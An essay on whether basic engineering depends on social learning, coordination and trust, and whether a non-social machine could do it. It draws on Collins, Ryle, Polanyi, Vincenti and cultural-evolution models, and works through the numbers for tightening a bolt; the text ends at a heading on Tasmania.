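# Whether Engineering Depends on Shared Know-How and Trust, and Whether a Non-Social Machine Could Do It

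## What the claim says and what "non-social" can mean

Engineering is the work of designing, making, testing and mending useful things, from suspension bridges to pipe brackets. Many people who study engineers think most of this work is left out when engineering is described as applied science, in which an engineer knows some physics, works out what follows for the job, and draws up a design. Engineers also learn their trade from others, get things built through others, and constantly rely on parts, figures and promises they have not checked. A machine with none of these ties to others might therefore be unable to engineer anything unaided, however well it reasoned.

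Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian of technology, stated the mild version of the claim at a US National Academy of Engineering symposium in 1990, when he said that engineering "functions inseparably from the society of which it is part". *Engineering Practice as an Emerging Field of Inquiry* starts its history of research on engineers' work from this remark. The philosopher Neil Levy applied a stronger version to artificial intelligence in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016). He argued that humans owe their success as a species mostly to culture and only partly to cleverness, so an AI with cleverness alone would probably achieve less than its admirers and critics expect.

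Levy calls the opposing picture the "Martian model", after the novel and film *The Martian*, in which a stranded astronaut survives by working things out. On the Martian model, general reasoning ability explains what humans can do, and a better reasoner would simply do more of it. Levy's evidence against it comes from explorers. Sea ice trapped two well-supplied British ships at King William Island in the Arctic in 1846, and everyone aboard died. Roald Amundsen later spent two winters on the same island and lived, because the Netsilik Inuit taught him how. (The astronaut is an odd mascot for lone reason, come to that. He has a space agency's training behind him and its equipment all around him.)

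The dispute is most interesting for small jobs, since a dam obviously needs many people because of its size. "Basic engineering" here means routine design, building, testing and repair, such as choosing and tightening a bolt, sizing a beam, wiring a motor, or finding out why a pump leaks and fixing it.

### Four claims that usually arrive as one

People who call engineering social tend to run several claims together. They need different evidence, so it helps to give each a name.

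The *learning claim* is that engineers get their know-how from other people. The sociologist Harry Collins holds a strong form of this claim, that human intelligence as a whole belongs to societies rather than to individuals.

The *coordination claim* is that engineers work by getting other people to do things. James Trevelyan, an engineer at the University of Western Australia who has studied fellow engineers at work, makes this claim most plainly. Trevelyan (2008) wrote that engineers deliver almost everything through the work of artisans, labourers, contractors and suppliers. In *Mind the Gaps*, Trevelyan (2010) added that engineering courses present practice as technical problem-solving and design, which cannot account for how much time engineers spend with other people.

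The *reliance claim* is that engineers depend on things they have not checked and mostly could not check in the time they have.

All three describe how humans do engineering and can be tested by observing humans. The *necessity claim*, by contrast, is that no agent at all could engineer without social learning, cooperation or norms. No amount of evidence that humans engineer socially can settle this. Levy concedes the point, remarking that people can outcompete birds without learning to fly, and he does not hold the necessity claim. He thinks unaided intelligence is *unlikely* to match culture, and says his argument is not decisive.

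It is also easy to confuse "impossible" with "hopelessly slow". Proof that a lone machine would need ten thousand years to make a decent pump would be important, but it would not establish the necessity claim, because the machine could still make the pump.

*Know-how* is the ability to do a task, as distinct from knowing facts about it. An apprentice can know that a bolt must be tight and still snap it by overtightening it. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Michael Polanyi named the idea, and Collins later distinguished *collective tacit knowledge*, which belongs to a community. Collins argues that a person can acquire it only by taking part in that community.

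*Social learning* means learning by watching others, taking lessons from them, copying them, or using what they left behind. Even a person working alone is learning socially if they use a handbook or take apart a scrapped gearbox. *Cumulative culture* is what social learning can build over generations: techniques that no individual could have invented alone. Levy's example is Inuit winter gear, which includes three differently designed layers of stockings inside two kinds of boot. *Technical reasoning*, by contrast, is an individual's ability to work out how objects and forces will behave. The lone reasoner in the Martian model has a great deal of this ability.

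*Trust* means relying on a person or institution that could let you down, without checking everything yourself. A climber relies on a rope but trusts the people who made and inspected it.

### Three machines

"Non-social" is just as slippery as "social", and arguments about AI often change its meaning halfway through.

A machine is *non-social in origin* if it learned nothing from other agents or their records. An example would be a machine alone on a rocky planet with cameras, arms, a furnace and an excellent learning program, but no data and no handbook, drawing or finished bolt to examine. It would have to learn about steel by heating rocks. But somebody built the machine, and the builders may have put some of their own know-how into the arms or the learning program. A strict version of the thought experiment would have to remove that know-how too, and it is hard to say how much would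 have to go.

Suppose a repair robot on a distant probe has lost radio contact but carries a complete engineering library and a drawer of spare parts. The robot is *non-social in operation*, because it exchanges nothing with other agents while it works. But nearly everything it relies on came from them. If the bolts in the drawer are made of the wrong steel, the repair may fail, so the robot still depends on honest suppliers.

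The last machine runs design and purchasing for a factory. It reads standards, negotiates with suppliers and pays its invoices on time because late payers get worse terms. It holds no norms and doesn't care about anyone, but its daily dealings are as social as any purchasing department's, so it is *non-social in motive* only.

The learning claim applies to the machine on the planet but is a weak objection to the other two. The coordination claim is a problem for the robot on the probe, at least once its drawer is empty. The factory system raises the question of whether an agent without norms can take part in trust or only exploit it.

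A language model trained on human text is social in origin, because its training data includes a large part of the written record of human technique. Levy anticipated something like this. He saw no obstacle to AIs acquiring culture, and imagined one learning human techniques from digitised journals, newspapers and novels. In a footnote he added that this works only if the contents of culture can be reduced to stated facts, and he doubts that all know-how can be. It is therefore an open question how much of this inheritance language models can learn from text. Their successes and failures at engineering cannot show whether the machine on the planet would succeed.

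### Tightening one bolt

NASA's *Fastener Design Manual* (1990) opens by warning that choosing bolts looks simple but is difficult. Tightening a bolt is a fair test case for all four claims because the arithmetic is short and most of the numbers in it don't come from physics.

A mechanic is tightening an M8 steel bolt of property class 8.8. "M8" means a metric thread of 8 mm nominal diameter, and the class is a strength grade. As he turns the bolt, it stretches slightly and, like a stretched spring, pulls the joined parts together with a force called the *preload*. Too little preload lets the joint loosen or leak, and too much permanently stretches or breaks the bolt. The mechanic cannot see the preload. A torque wrench measures only how hard he is twisting the bolt (the torque), so he needs to know how much preload a given torque produces.

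The calculation starts from the *proof load*, the pull a bolt must bear without permanent stretch. It is the thread's effective cross-section, called the stress area, times the proof strength of the steel:

$$F_{\text{proof}} = 36.6\ \text{mm}^2 \times 580\ \text{N/mm}^2 \approx 21{,}200\ \text{N}$$

The international standard, ISO's *Mechanical properties of fasteners* (1988), lists the same three values for this bolt. So do the tables of a later edition in Bossard's *Mechanical and physical properties of screws according to ISO 898, part 1* (2023). A usual target for preload is 75% of the proof load, which comes to about 15,900 N, or 15.9 kN, roughly the weight of a family car. Then torque is a coefficient K times diameter times preload:

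$$T = K d F = 0.2 \times 0.008\ \text{m} \times 15{,}900\ \text{N} \approx 25\ \text{N m}$$

So the mechanic sets the wrench to 25 newton-metres. How much of that could a lone reasoner have derived?

Physics supplies the form of both equations. Force is stress times area. A screw thread is a ramp wrapped round a cylinder, and the mechanics of a load on a ramp with friction gives K. Barrett (1990), in *Fastener Torque*, the torque chapter of the NASA manual, prints the result:

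$$K = \frac{d_m}{2d}\cdot\frac{\tan\psi + \mu\sec\alpha}{1-\mu\tan\psi\sec\alpha} + 0.625\,\mu_c$$

Here $d_m$ is the mean diameter of the thread, $\psi$ the slope of the ramp, $\alpha$ the angle of the thread's flanks from the perpendicular to the bolt's axis (30° for a metric thread), $\mu$ the friction coefficient in the threads and $\mu_c$ the friction coefficient under the bolt head. The factor 0.625 is for a head of ordinary proportions. For an M8 thread with a friction coefficient of 0.15 in both places, K is 0.197, which rounds to the familiar 0.2. With these values, only about an eighth of the torque goes into stretching the bolt, and the rest goes into overcoming friction.

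But the 0.15 comes from measurement, not from the mechanics. Barrett gives friction coefficients from 0.04 to 1.10, depending on materials and lubricant, warns against using K = 0.2 blindly, and suggests 0.15 as a more realistic K for steel on steel. If K is 0.15, the same 25 N m pulls the bolt to its full proof load, leaving no margin. If the threads are slippery enough for a K of 0.133, which Barrett's table pairs with a friction coefficient of 0.10, the preload reaches nearly 24 kN, and a bolt of the minimum permitted strength begins to stretch permanently.

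Bolts tightened to the same torque can end up with very different preloads. NASA (2021), in its standard for bolted joints in spaceflight hardware, reports a test in which technicians tightened ten sets of 3/8-inch hardware to the same torque, three times each. The preloads ran from 3,054 to 7,760 pounds, with an average that implies a K of 0.254. NASA calls that spread unusually high and advises engineers to look for the cause. For torque control, it generally requires them to test at least six sets of the actual hardware, normally three times each, with the lubricant and application method they will use in flight. One reason is that the result changes if someone greases only under the head instead of under both the head and the nut. This is mundane know-how, and in this case people have written it down.

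Other inputs are conventions. Nothing in nature favours the 1.25 mm pitch of a standard M8 thread. Committees drafted the ISO standard, and national bodies adopted it by vote. The stress area is also a convention. The formula in Fastenal's *Mechanical Properties of Metric Fasteners* treats the thread as a plain rod whose diameter is midway between two standard thread diameters. The 75% figure is a cautious choice from a range. The US Department of Defense's bolt-tightening handbook, *MIL-HDBK-60* (1990), puts usual maximum preloads at 75 to 90% of yield strength or proof load, and notes that designers often go past yield when the bolt is ductile and the load steady.

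According to Westfield Fasteners' *Strength Specifications of Metric Threaded Fasteners*, the "8.8" on the bolt head means a tensile strength of at least 800 MPa, with yielding at 80% of that. The mechanic trusts the maker's marking. He cannot see whether the maker heat-treated the steel properly, and sellers of counterfeit bolts rely on that. The mechanic also trusts whoever last calibrated the wrench. NASA guards against misplaced trust in either with rules on purchasing, inspection, calibration, training and records.

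| Input | Where it comes from | How an agent could manage without it |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the two equations | Physics | Derive it |
| Thread shape and pitch | Convention | Pick any thread, if it also makes the nut |
| Stress area, 36.6 mm² | Convention | Pull sample bolts and record the load directly |
| Proof strength, 580 MPa | Measurement, plus an agreed minimum | Pull sample bolts until they stop springing back |
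| Preload at 75% of proof | Convention | Set its own margin from its own failures |
| K = 0.2 | Inherited measurement | Measure friction, or measure the bolt's stretch |
| "8.8" on the head | Trust in the maker | Test samples from each batch |
| Reading on the wrench | Trust in the calibrator | Hang a known weight on a lever |

The right-hand column is a problem for the necessity claim because a patient agent with the right instruments could manage every entry in it. K is the clearest case, since an agent can bypass it by measuring how much the bolt stretches. At 75% of proof load, a 40 mm length of this bolt grows by about 0.08 mm, which a micrometer can detect. According to the Department of Defense, controlling preload by stretch is accurate to 3 to 5%, compared with 25% for a torque wrench, but costs about ten times as much. Mechanics use an inherited K to avoid that expense.

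The phrase "with the right instruments" is awkward for the other side, because the machine on the rocky planet has no micrometer and no bolt. To make a class 8.8 bolt to the ISO recipe, it needs steel with the right carbon content, which it must quench and then temper at 425 °C or above. It also needs a thermometer, a furnace lining that survives the heat and some way to cut a thread. Each of these depends on its own inherited inputs, generally more of them than the bolt does.

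## The argument that know-how cannot all be written down

If somebody sent the machine on the rocky planet a complete engineering library, with volumes on steel, furnaces, thermometers and threads, the machine would no longer be non-social in origin, but it would still have no teacher or colleagues. Some philosophers and sociologists have argued since the 1940s that books cannot hold all the know-how a trade needs. If they are right, the machine would have to find some other way to get the rest, which engineers usually learn from one another.

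### A rule for using the rule

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that acting intelligently means considering some truths and then applying them. He imagined a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The weak player memorises them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position in front of him. A further maxim about when to use the others would raise the same difficulty.

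Hertzberg (2023) argues in *Acting Automatically* that assembly instructions help only a reader who already knows what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If every skill worked by following instructions, then following instructions, which is itself a skill, would need its own instructions, and so on without end.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets the argument out formally. In simplified form it needs three assumptions:

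1. To do anything, a person must use her knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact.
3. To use a fact, a person must first consider it.

Considering a fact is also something people do. So before a person can consider the fact about screwdrivers, she must know how to consider it. That means knowing another fact, which she must consider first, and so on without end. She would never pick up the screwdriver. People do pick up screwdrivers, so at least one of the assumptions is false, and Ryle concluded that know-how does not consist in knowing facts.

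Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowing How* (2001) that know-how can be knowledge of facts. They hold that only intentional actions draw on know-how, so a clown uses it when he tumbles on purpose, unlike a clumsy person who trips. But people often use facts without intentionally considering them. A driver can use her knowledge that a light is red to brake without deliberately thinking about it first. On their view, using a fact therefore need not draw on further know-how, so the regress stops at once.

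They hold that knowing how to do something means knowing that a particular way of doing it is a way one could do it oneself. Part of their argument is that "she knows how to wire a motor" appears to have the same grammatical form as "she knows where to buy a motor", which clearly reports knowledge of a fact. The standard objection is that someone can know the relevant fact and still not know how to do the thing. For example, a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "that is a way you could swim too". The beginner believes her but still doesn't know how to swim.

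Stanley and Williamson answer that a real swimmer knows the same fact under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly, in a form that can guide her movements. Critics suspect that this is just know-how renamed. Carlotta Pavese, a philosopher who agrees with them, has tried to clarify the idea by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations the machine can already perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* replies that the regress comes back, because one can still ask whether a person grasps the fact in the correct mode.

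This dispute matters less for engineering than one might expect. If Stanley and Williamson are right, knowing how to weld is knowing a fact, but a beginner can read that fact in a book and still not know it in the practical form, so reading is still not enough. If Ryle is right, some abilities have to work without consulting instructions, and computers already have such abilities. A processor adds two numbers because of how its circuits are wired, without looking up a rule for adding. The regress is therefore a good argument against an agent made only of instructions, which nobody is proposing to build.

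Ryle's argument also doesn't show that know-how must come from other people. He thought that people learn methods by training rather than by being told, through exercises "corrected by criticisms and inspired by examples". Although such training seems to need a teacher, he added that a well-trained recruit learns how to teach himself. He also didn't think that skill was beyond words. He wrote that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he mentioned Mrs Beeton's recipes as a case where somebody had extracted the principles of a practice. His point was that there were good cooks before there were recipes, and that reciting a recipe is not the same as being able to cook.

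### Unwritten and unwritable

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how they do it.

Polanyi's other well-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into the fall, and the turn pushes her upright again. Treating bicycle and rider as a simple leaning body, the radius of the curve that just balances a tilt of angle $\theta$ at speed $v$ is

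$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\theta}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 5 metres per second and a tilt of 5°, the radius is about 29 metres. At half that speed it is about 7 metres. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and a wobbling learner has no time to work it out.

Polanyi's written instructions for balancing a bicycle are no use to human learners because they think too slowly to apply them. Harry Collins himself makes this point in a passage quoted in Commoncog's blog post *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, where he grants that an android with a quick enough brain could learn to balance from the instructions.

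Faces are a harder case, because nobody has written a usable rule for recognising them, but computers have learned to recognise them from large numbers of examples. This counts against the argument that a machine cannot do a task if people cannot say how they do it. An engineer may fail to write down her know-how because she never tried, because words convey it poorly, or because it cannot be written down. Even in the last case, a machine might learn it from examples.

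### Collins's three kinds

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins classified tacit knowledge by what keeps it tacit.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't. They may keep it secret, find it tedious to write out, or not realise that it matters. Suppose everybody in a workshop greases both the bolt head and the nut, and the workshop's torque figures are right only for bolts greased that way. Nobody mentions the grease to a customer, because nobody there has ever done it differently. Collins's favourite example is a gas laser that early builders often could not get to work from circuit diagrams, because one lead had to be short and the diagrams did not show it.

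In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) say that people can in principle make relational knowledge explicit, but that more of it keeps arriving as people invent things. Any active field will therefore always contain some that nobody has made explicit yet. That matters a good deal for someone copying last year's laser, but it should matter less for bolts and pumps, where people have had a century or more to find out what the diagrams left out.

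*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. A fitter feels through the wrench handle when a bolt starts to yield, and a welder keeps the arc at the right length without measuring it. Machines can often do such tasks differently. Some power wrenches measure how fast the torque rises as the bolt turns, and stop when that rate drops.

The home bread machine is a good example of how engineers get from a bodily skill to a machine. In 1985 the Japanese company Matsushita could not get its prototype to knead dough properly. Ikuko Tanaka, a member of the software team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel, and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. After a year of trials the engineers reproduced the effect, partly by putting ribs inside the dough case. The finished machine needs no hands and no apprenticeship. (Tanaka did need one, though, so the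 story is no help to anyone who thinks the design owed nothing to social learning. A lone developer would have had to find the twist by ruining a lot of dough.)

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, which he says is a different kind of problem from balancing. A cyclist has to know how to catch a driver's eye at a junction, and the right way to do it in Amsterdam may be wrong in Delhi. An engineering example is the common drawing note "break sharp edges". How much to take off depends on whether the part is going into a tractor or a surgical tool, what the inspector usually accepts, and what the customer complained about last time, and a newcomer learns this by working at the firm.

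Commoncog's example is the Toyota Production System, the carmaker's method of organising its factories. Taiichi Ohno, who developed it, published a book about it in 1988, but the book did not lead Toyota's competitors to adopt it widely. Even competitors that hired Toyota's experts could not reproduce the system, while new employees at Toyota learned it quickly.

Only collective knowledge gives the necessity claim real support. People can write down relational knowledge, and somatic knowledge reflects the limits of human bodies, which a machine need not share. If Collins is right that an agent can acquire collective knowledge only by taking part in a community, the machine on the rocky planet cannot acquire it.

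But the necessity claim also requires basic engineering to be impossible without collective knowledge, and the examples don't establish that. The note about sharp edges is hard to interpret because other people wrote it and other people will inspect the result. A machine making a pump for its own use can choose how much metal to remove and then test whether the pump works. Toyota's system is largely a way of getting thousands of people to work well together, a problem a lone agent doesn't have. Collective knowledge looks indispensable for engineering *in a human society*, but the argument that it is needed to make a pump that moves water is much weaker.

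*Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of Collins's book, questions whether collective knowledge has to stay tacit. It argues that if people can detect the cues to what is appropriate in a given setting, then somebody could in principle identify those cues and program them into a machine. Collins replies that the knowledge is located in the society as a whole and so must remain tacit.

### Knowledge that is neither physics nor bodily skill

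Tacit knowledge is only part of what a physics textbook leaves out.

 Walter Vincenti, in his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), sorted the knowledge that designers use into six categories. All six turn up in a bolted joint:

| Vincenti's category | In a bolted joint |
|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | A stretched bolt clamps parts together like a spring |
| Criteria and specifications | Preload at 75% of proof load |
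| Theoretical tools | The torque equation |
| Quantitative data | Friction coefficients and proof strengths |
| Practical considerations | Leaving room to get a wrench onto the head |
| Design instrumentalities | Knowing what to settle first, and when a rough answer will do |

Of the six kinds of engineering knowledge, only the theoretical tools are mostly physics and mathematics, and none is a bodily skill. Most of this knowledge can be written down. The most likely exceptions are the practical considerations, which designers tend to learn on the job, and the judgement they use in designing.

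In *What Engineers Know*, an interview with Invention & Technology, Vincenti described how engineers acquire such knowledge. In the late 1840s Robert Stephenson had to carry a railway over the Menai Strait in Wales. British engineers thought a suspension bridge too flexible for trains, and an arch would have obstructed the masts of the Royal Navy's ships. Stephenson decided to run the trains through two box beams of wrought-iron plate, with unsupported spans of 450 feet. He and his colleagues found in tests that the main danger was local buckling, in which the thin plate at the top of the beam crumples under compression.

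No theory of this existed. Engineers built only a few more bridges of the type, but they used what they had learned from the tests in cranes and ships' hulls, and eventually in aircraft. Vincenti called the process "blind variation and selective retention", a phrase he borrowed from the psychologist Donald Campbell. To gain entirely new knowledge, people have to try things whose outcome they cannot foresee, and keep what works.

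The need to leave room for the navy's masts was a social constraint, and Stephenson did not work alone. But the buckling was a physical property of iron plate, and a lone agent with enough iron could have discovered it in the same way. Vincenti had little patience with the idea that technology is mostly "socially constructed". He remembered struggling with physical constraints, and wondered what he had been doing for thirty-five years as an engineer if that idea was true.

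### What Collins said machines could not do

Collins has written about the limits of machines for decades, and his position has changed as the machines have. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he looks back over these changes.

In *Artificial Experts* (1990), Collins criticized expert systems, programs whose developers interviewed specialists and coded their answers as rules. He objected that people often follow a rule by knowing when to break it, which a program with a fixed list of rules cannot do. In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), he and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguished *mimeomorphic* from *polimorphic* actions. A mimeomorphic action, such as a salute, can be the same movement every time. A polimorphic action, such as a greeting, has to change with the social setting, and someone who repeats it mechanically may seem hostile or mad. Setting a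 wrench to 25 newton-metres is like a salute, and telling a customer that he has chosen the wrong bolt is more like a greeting. By 2010 Collins held that only humans could perform polimorphic actions. He also argued that a machine that had learned to drive would not adapt to foreign driving habits as a human visitor does.

By the time *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) came out, neural networks, which learn from examples, had displaced hand-written rules. Collins still thought that machines could not be socialised, and he pointed to their failure on Winograd schemas, short questions that take common sense to answer. One example is what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Collins reports that AI companies either refused to enter a New York contest using such questions or entered programs that performed "abjectly".

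That evidence no longer holds, because language models now answer such questions easily and handle much writing whose meaning depends on its context. The driving prediction is harder to judge. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but their operators first map and test in each city, whereas a tourist can learn to drive in Hanoi without that preparation.

Collins concedes that language models come nearer to socialisation than any earlier AI, and Collins and Thorne call the models' success a triumph of the sociology of knowledge. This claim has some merit, since the models improved by absorbing what human communities had written. But they did so by reading, with some correction from human trainers, and without growing up or serving an apprenticeship in a community. How much they gained from reading should surprise anyone who thought that taking part was the only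 way to acquire such abilities.

Collins's own research gives a reason to expect this. He argues that a person can become fluent in a specialist field through long immersion in its language, without practising it, because "language contains practice". He spent 45 years among physicists who study gravitational waves, and twice passed a test in which he had to answer questions as if he were one of them. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in one technical sense, where it means rules that shape a system's behaviour without being explicitly represented in it.

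But Collins learned from talk, and he now thinks the main gap is between talk and text. He once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a competently written paper in which a physics professor attacked their methods. They chose not to pursue it. Some had never heard of the author or the journal, and some recognised the style of a crank paper. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements mostly through conversation in small, closed groups, which language models cannot join. Engineers have similar knowledge, such as which suppliers overstate performance in their data sheets, and they may be reluctant to write it down.

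In April 2025, Collins and Thorne also tested language models and people on a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host then opens another box to reveal a goat, and switching to the last box doubles the chance of winning the car. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse and asked whether the contestant should switch. All 20 language models answered yes, while all ten people whose answers the researchers counted raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have the goat.

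The contrast is striking, but the human sample was small, and the researchers had discarded four other replies, two of them because they gave no explanation. Collins and Thorne also predict that models will soon get the question right because people will have written about it, so by their account a later success would not count against them. Another result in the same paper fits their theory less well. ChatGPT had failed a version of the puzzle with glass doors and later learned to solve it. Collins then tried a variant with opaque doors, in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly, which Collins and Thorne call puzzling.

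Their boldest claim is that language models fail whenever they are asked a new kind of question that the written record does not discuss, and that they match PhD students at searching the literature but not at original thought. This is not true in general. By late 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so there was no written solution for them to absorb. The group's newest paper, *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge* (2026), is more modest and classifies 13 ways in which models go wrong. According to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), one weakness it describes is a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not there is a reliable basis for an answer. That habit would be dangerous in an engineer, but it does not prove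 that a machine could never do engineering.

Collins and Thorne allow an exception for what they call "hypernormal" science, in which researchers agree so completely on assumptions and procedures that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They see no reason why machines should not contribute there. They might put mathematical proofs in this category. Much basic engineering seems to belong there too, since the procedures for sizing a beam or tightening a bolt are settled and published. Collins's position in 2026 is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that a machine could learn a workshop's unrecorded habits from a library than to doubt that it could learn to tighten a bolt.

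## Models and experiments on how techniques accumulate

Somebody first had to develop the workshop habits that Collins thinks people cannot learn in a library. Anthropologists, psychologists and archaeologists disagree about how much understanding this took. If people developed techniques mainly by reasoning, a good enough reasoner could probably rebuild them. But if they mainly copied one another and made small improvements over many generations, intelligence may not make up for lacking what earlier generations passed on.

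### A rule nobody had to understand

A medieval mason building a stone arch had to decide how thick to make its supporting walls. An arch pushes outwards as well as down, so it can push over a thin wall, but a thick wall wastes stone and space. Head masons often could not read or calculate a ratio, but they had a rule from late antiquity that needed only rope and chalk. The engineer Bill Hammack explains this rule in his speech *Reclaiming Engineering in the Minds of the Public* (2021).

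The mason laid a rope along the curve of the arch from one foot to the other. He cut it to that length, folded it in three, chalked the folds, and used them to mark the same points on the arch. Then he stretched a rope straight from one mark to the nearer foot and continued the line beyond the foot for the same distance. The horizontal distance from the foot to the end of that line was the thickness of the wall.

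For a semicircular arch, the mark falls 60° round from the foot and the wall comes out at a quarter of the span. In one common kind of pointed arch, each side is part of a circle whose radius equals the span $S$. The mark then falls 40° round, and the thickness is

$$t = S(1-\cos 40^\circ) \approx 0.23\,S$$

So the rule gives the pointed arch a slightly thinner wall. A taller arch of the same span and weight pushes outwards less, so the mason changed the thickness in the right direction without knowing anything about forces.

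He also didn't know why the rule was safe. A stone column would have to be 6,500 feet tall to crush the stones at its base, and the spire of Salisbury Cathedral is 404 feet tall. Since the stone was never close to crushing, a shape that was stable in a chapel was also stable in a cathedral. The same rule would be disastrous for a skyscraper. Builders dropped the rule when they turned to iron and steel. Masons had passed it on by word of mouth, so historians later had to piece it together from fifteenth-century pamphlets and measurements of the buildings.

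*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) argues that much of human technology develops through people copying what works, often without knowing why, and that this copying has let them settle almost everywhere on land. The paper imagines someone who notices that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is also thicker, tapers less, and has a different plait attaching the sinew that strengthens it. The nephew copies all three features, though only the plait makes a difference. If people keep copying the best bows, the better plait spreads anyway. Someone who copies the shape from one expert and the plait from another may make a better bow than either expert's without inventing anything.

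Techniques can also improve by accident. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, but it veered off course before he could pick up his gun and aim. He fastened a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, in imitation of a European ship's rudder, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied it badly and hid their crude rudders below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates turned out to keep the kayak steady enough to shoot from, and over the next fifty years hunters refined them into a proper keel.

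Boyd and colleagues also explain why it helps to start from somebody else's bow. Unless a design is already perfect, about half of all very small random changes improve it, but large random changes seldom do. Tinkering with a decent bow is therefore much easier than designing one from scratch. But a tinkerer whom nobody copies takes his improvements to the grave, and the next person has to start again. (A machine that kept its records and did not die would be spared this particular difficulty.)

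Copying alone does not make a population better off, however. Suppose a good bow gives a hunter a benefit of 100, but working out the design takes effort equivalent to 20, leaving a net benefit of 80. A copier avoids that effort. But conditions change, and the more people copy each other, the likelier it is that a copied bow was designed for wood that no longer grows nearby. Copying spreads until copiers also average 80, leaving the population no better off than if everyone had worked alone. Boyd and colleagues point out that the average rises only if copying also helps people produce better techniques, for example because they copy selectively or improve on what they copy.

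### Working it out

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives reasoning a much larger role. In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), he argues that humans overcome the defences of plants and animals by working out causes and effects in their heads. They can invent a trap in an afternoon, while their prey can evolve a defence only over many generations.

Pinker quotes the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's description of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon. The hunters had smoked an armadillo's burrow and sealed the exits, but they dug several holes without finding the animal. One of them then tied a knot in the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it, while the others put their ears to the ground and marked where they heard the knot. He broke the vine off at the entrance and laid it along the ground to show the burrow's length and direction. They dug at the mark and found the armadillo on the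 first attempt.

Reasoning can also succeed after generations of tinkering have failed. According to Hammack, hundreds of British inventors patented steam turbines in the early nineteenth century, and none of the turbines worked. High-pressure steam released all at once rushes out at about 1,200 miles an hour, fast enough to cut through metal blades and spin the machine to pieces. Charles Parsons solved the problem in 1885 by letting the steam expand a little at a time past thirty bladed wheels. He calculated the number of wheels and the spacing of the blades using William Rankine's method for finding the speed of steam and Henri Victor Regnault's tables of its properties. Even this strong example of technical reasoning relied on other people's work, including measurements that took Regnault nearly thirty years.

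The two sides partly agree. Pinker thinks reasoning is useful partly because people learn from others and cooperate, and Boyd and colleagues accept that humans are probably better than chimpanzees at reasoning about causes. They disagree about what usually happens when a technique improves. Pinker thinks somebody has normally understood why the new version is better, while Boyd and colleagues expect people to use and even improve many things that nobody understands.

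### How many people it takes to keep a skill

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned the copying account into a mathematical model. Suppose $N$ people make fishing nets, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker. Most learners end up worse than the master, but a few do better, through luck or a useful mistake. Henrich assumes the learners' skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its peak is $a$ below the master's skill, and $b$ measures how widely the learners vary.

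The average of a Gumbel distribution is $0.577b$ above its peak. To find how good the best of $N$ people is likely to be, call the peak $m$. The chance that one person's skill is below some level $x$ is the expression in brackets below. The chance that all $N$ are below it is that expression to the power $N$:

$$\left[e^{-e^{-(x-m)/b}}\right]^N = e^{-e^{-(x-m-b\ln N)/b}}$$

This is the same curve moved up by $b\ln N$, so the best of $N$ people will typically stand that far above the average. Their learners then fall short of them by an average of $a - 0.577b$. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the gain minus the loss:

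$$\Delta\bar z = b\ln N - (a - 0.577b) = -a + b(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Skill therefore grows only if $N$ is larger than

$$N^* = e^{a/b - 0.577}$$

A skill for which $a/b$ is 5 needs about 83 people, and one for which it is 7 needs about 616. The number rises steeply because fewer learners beat the master, about one in 150 when the ratio is 5 and about one in 1,100 when it is 7. If $a$ is five points of skill and $b$ is one point, a group of 20 loses about 1.4 points per generation, while a group of 500 gains about 1.8. Variety in learners' mistakes helps, because if they all make the same ones, there are fewer lucky learners to copy.

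In the model, improvement requires many learners only because the average learner does worse than the master. If $a$ were less than $0.577b$, the average learner would do better than the master, $N^*$ would be below 1, and a single line of learners could keep improving indefinitely. Henrich accepts that this may happen with simple techniques, because people can correct their mistakes by practice and experiment. He thinks it is rare for technologies such as canoes and blowguns, because people will already have made the improvements that ordinary experience suggests.

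Henrich also notes that $a$ and $b$ depend on how human minds learn as well as on the task, so the figures of 83 and 616 for nets assume human learners. A learner that copied more exactly, or tested its own work more thoroughly, would have a lower threshold or none at all.

### Tasmania

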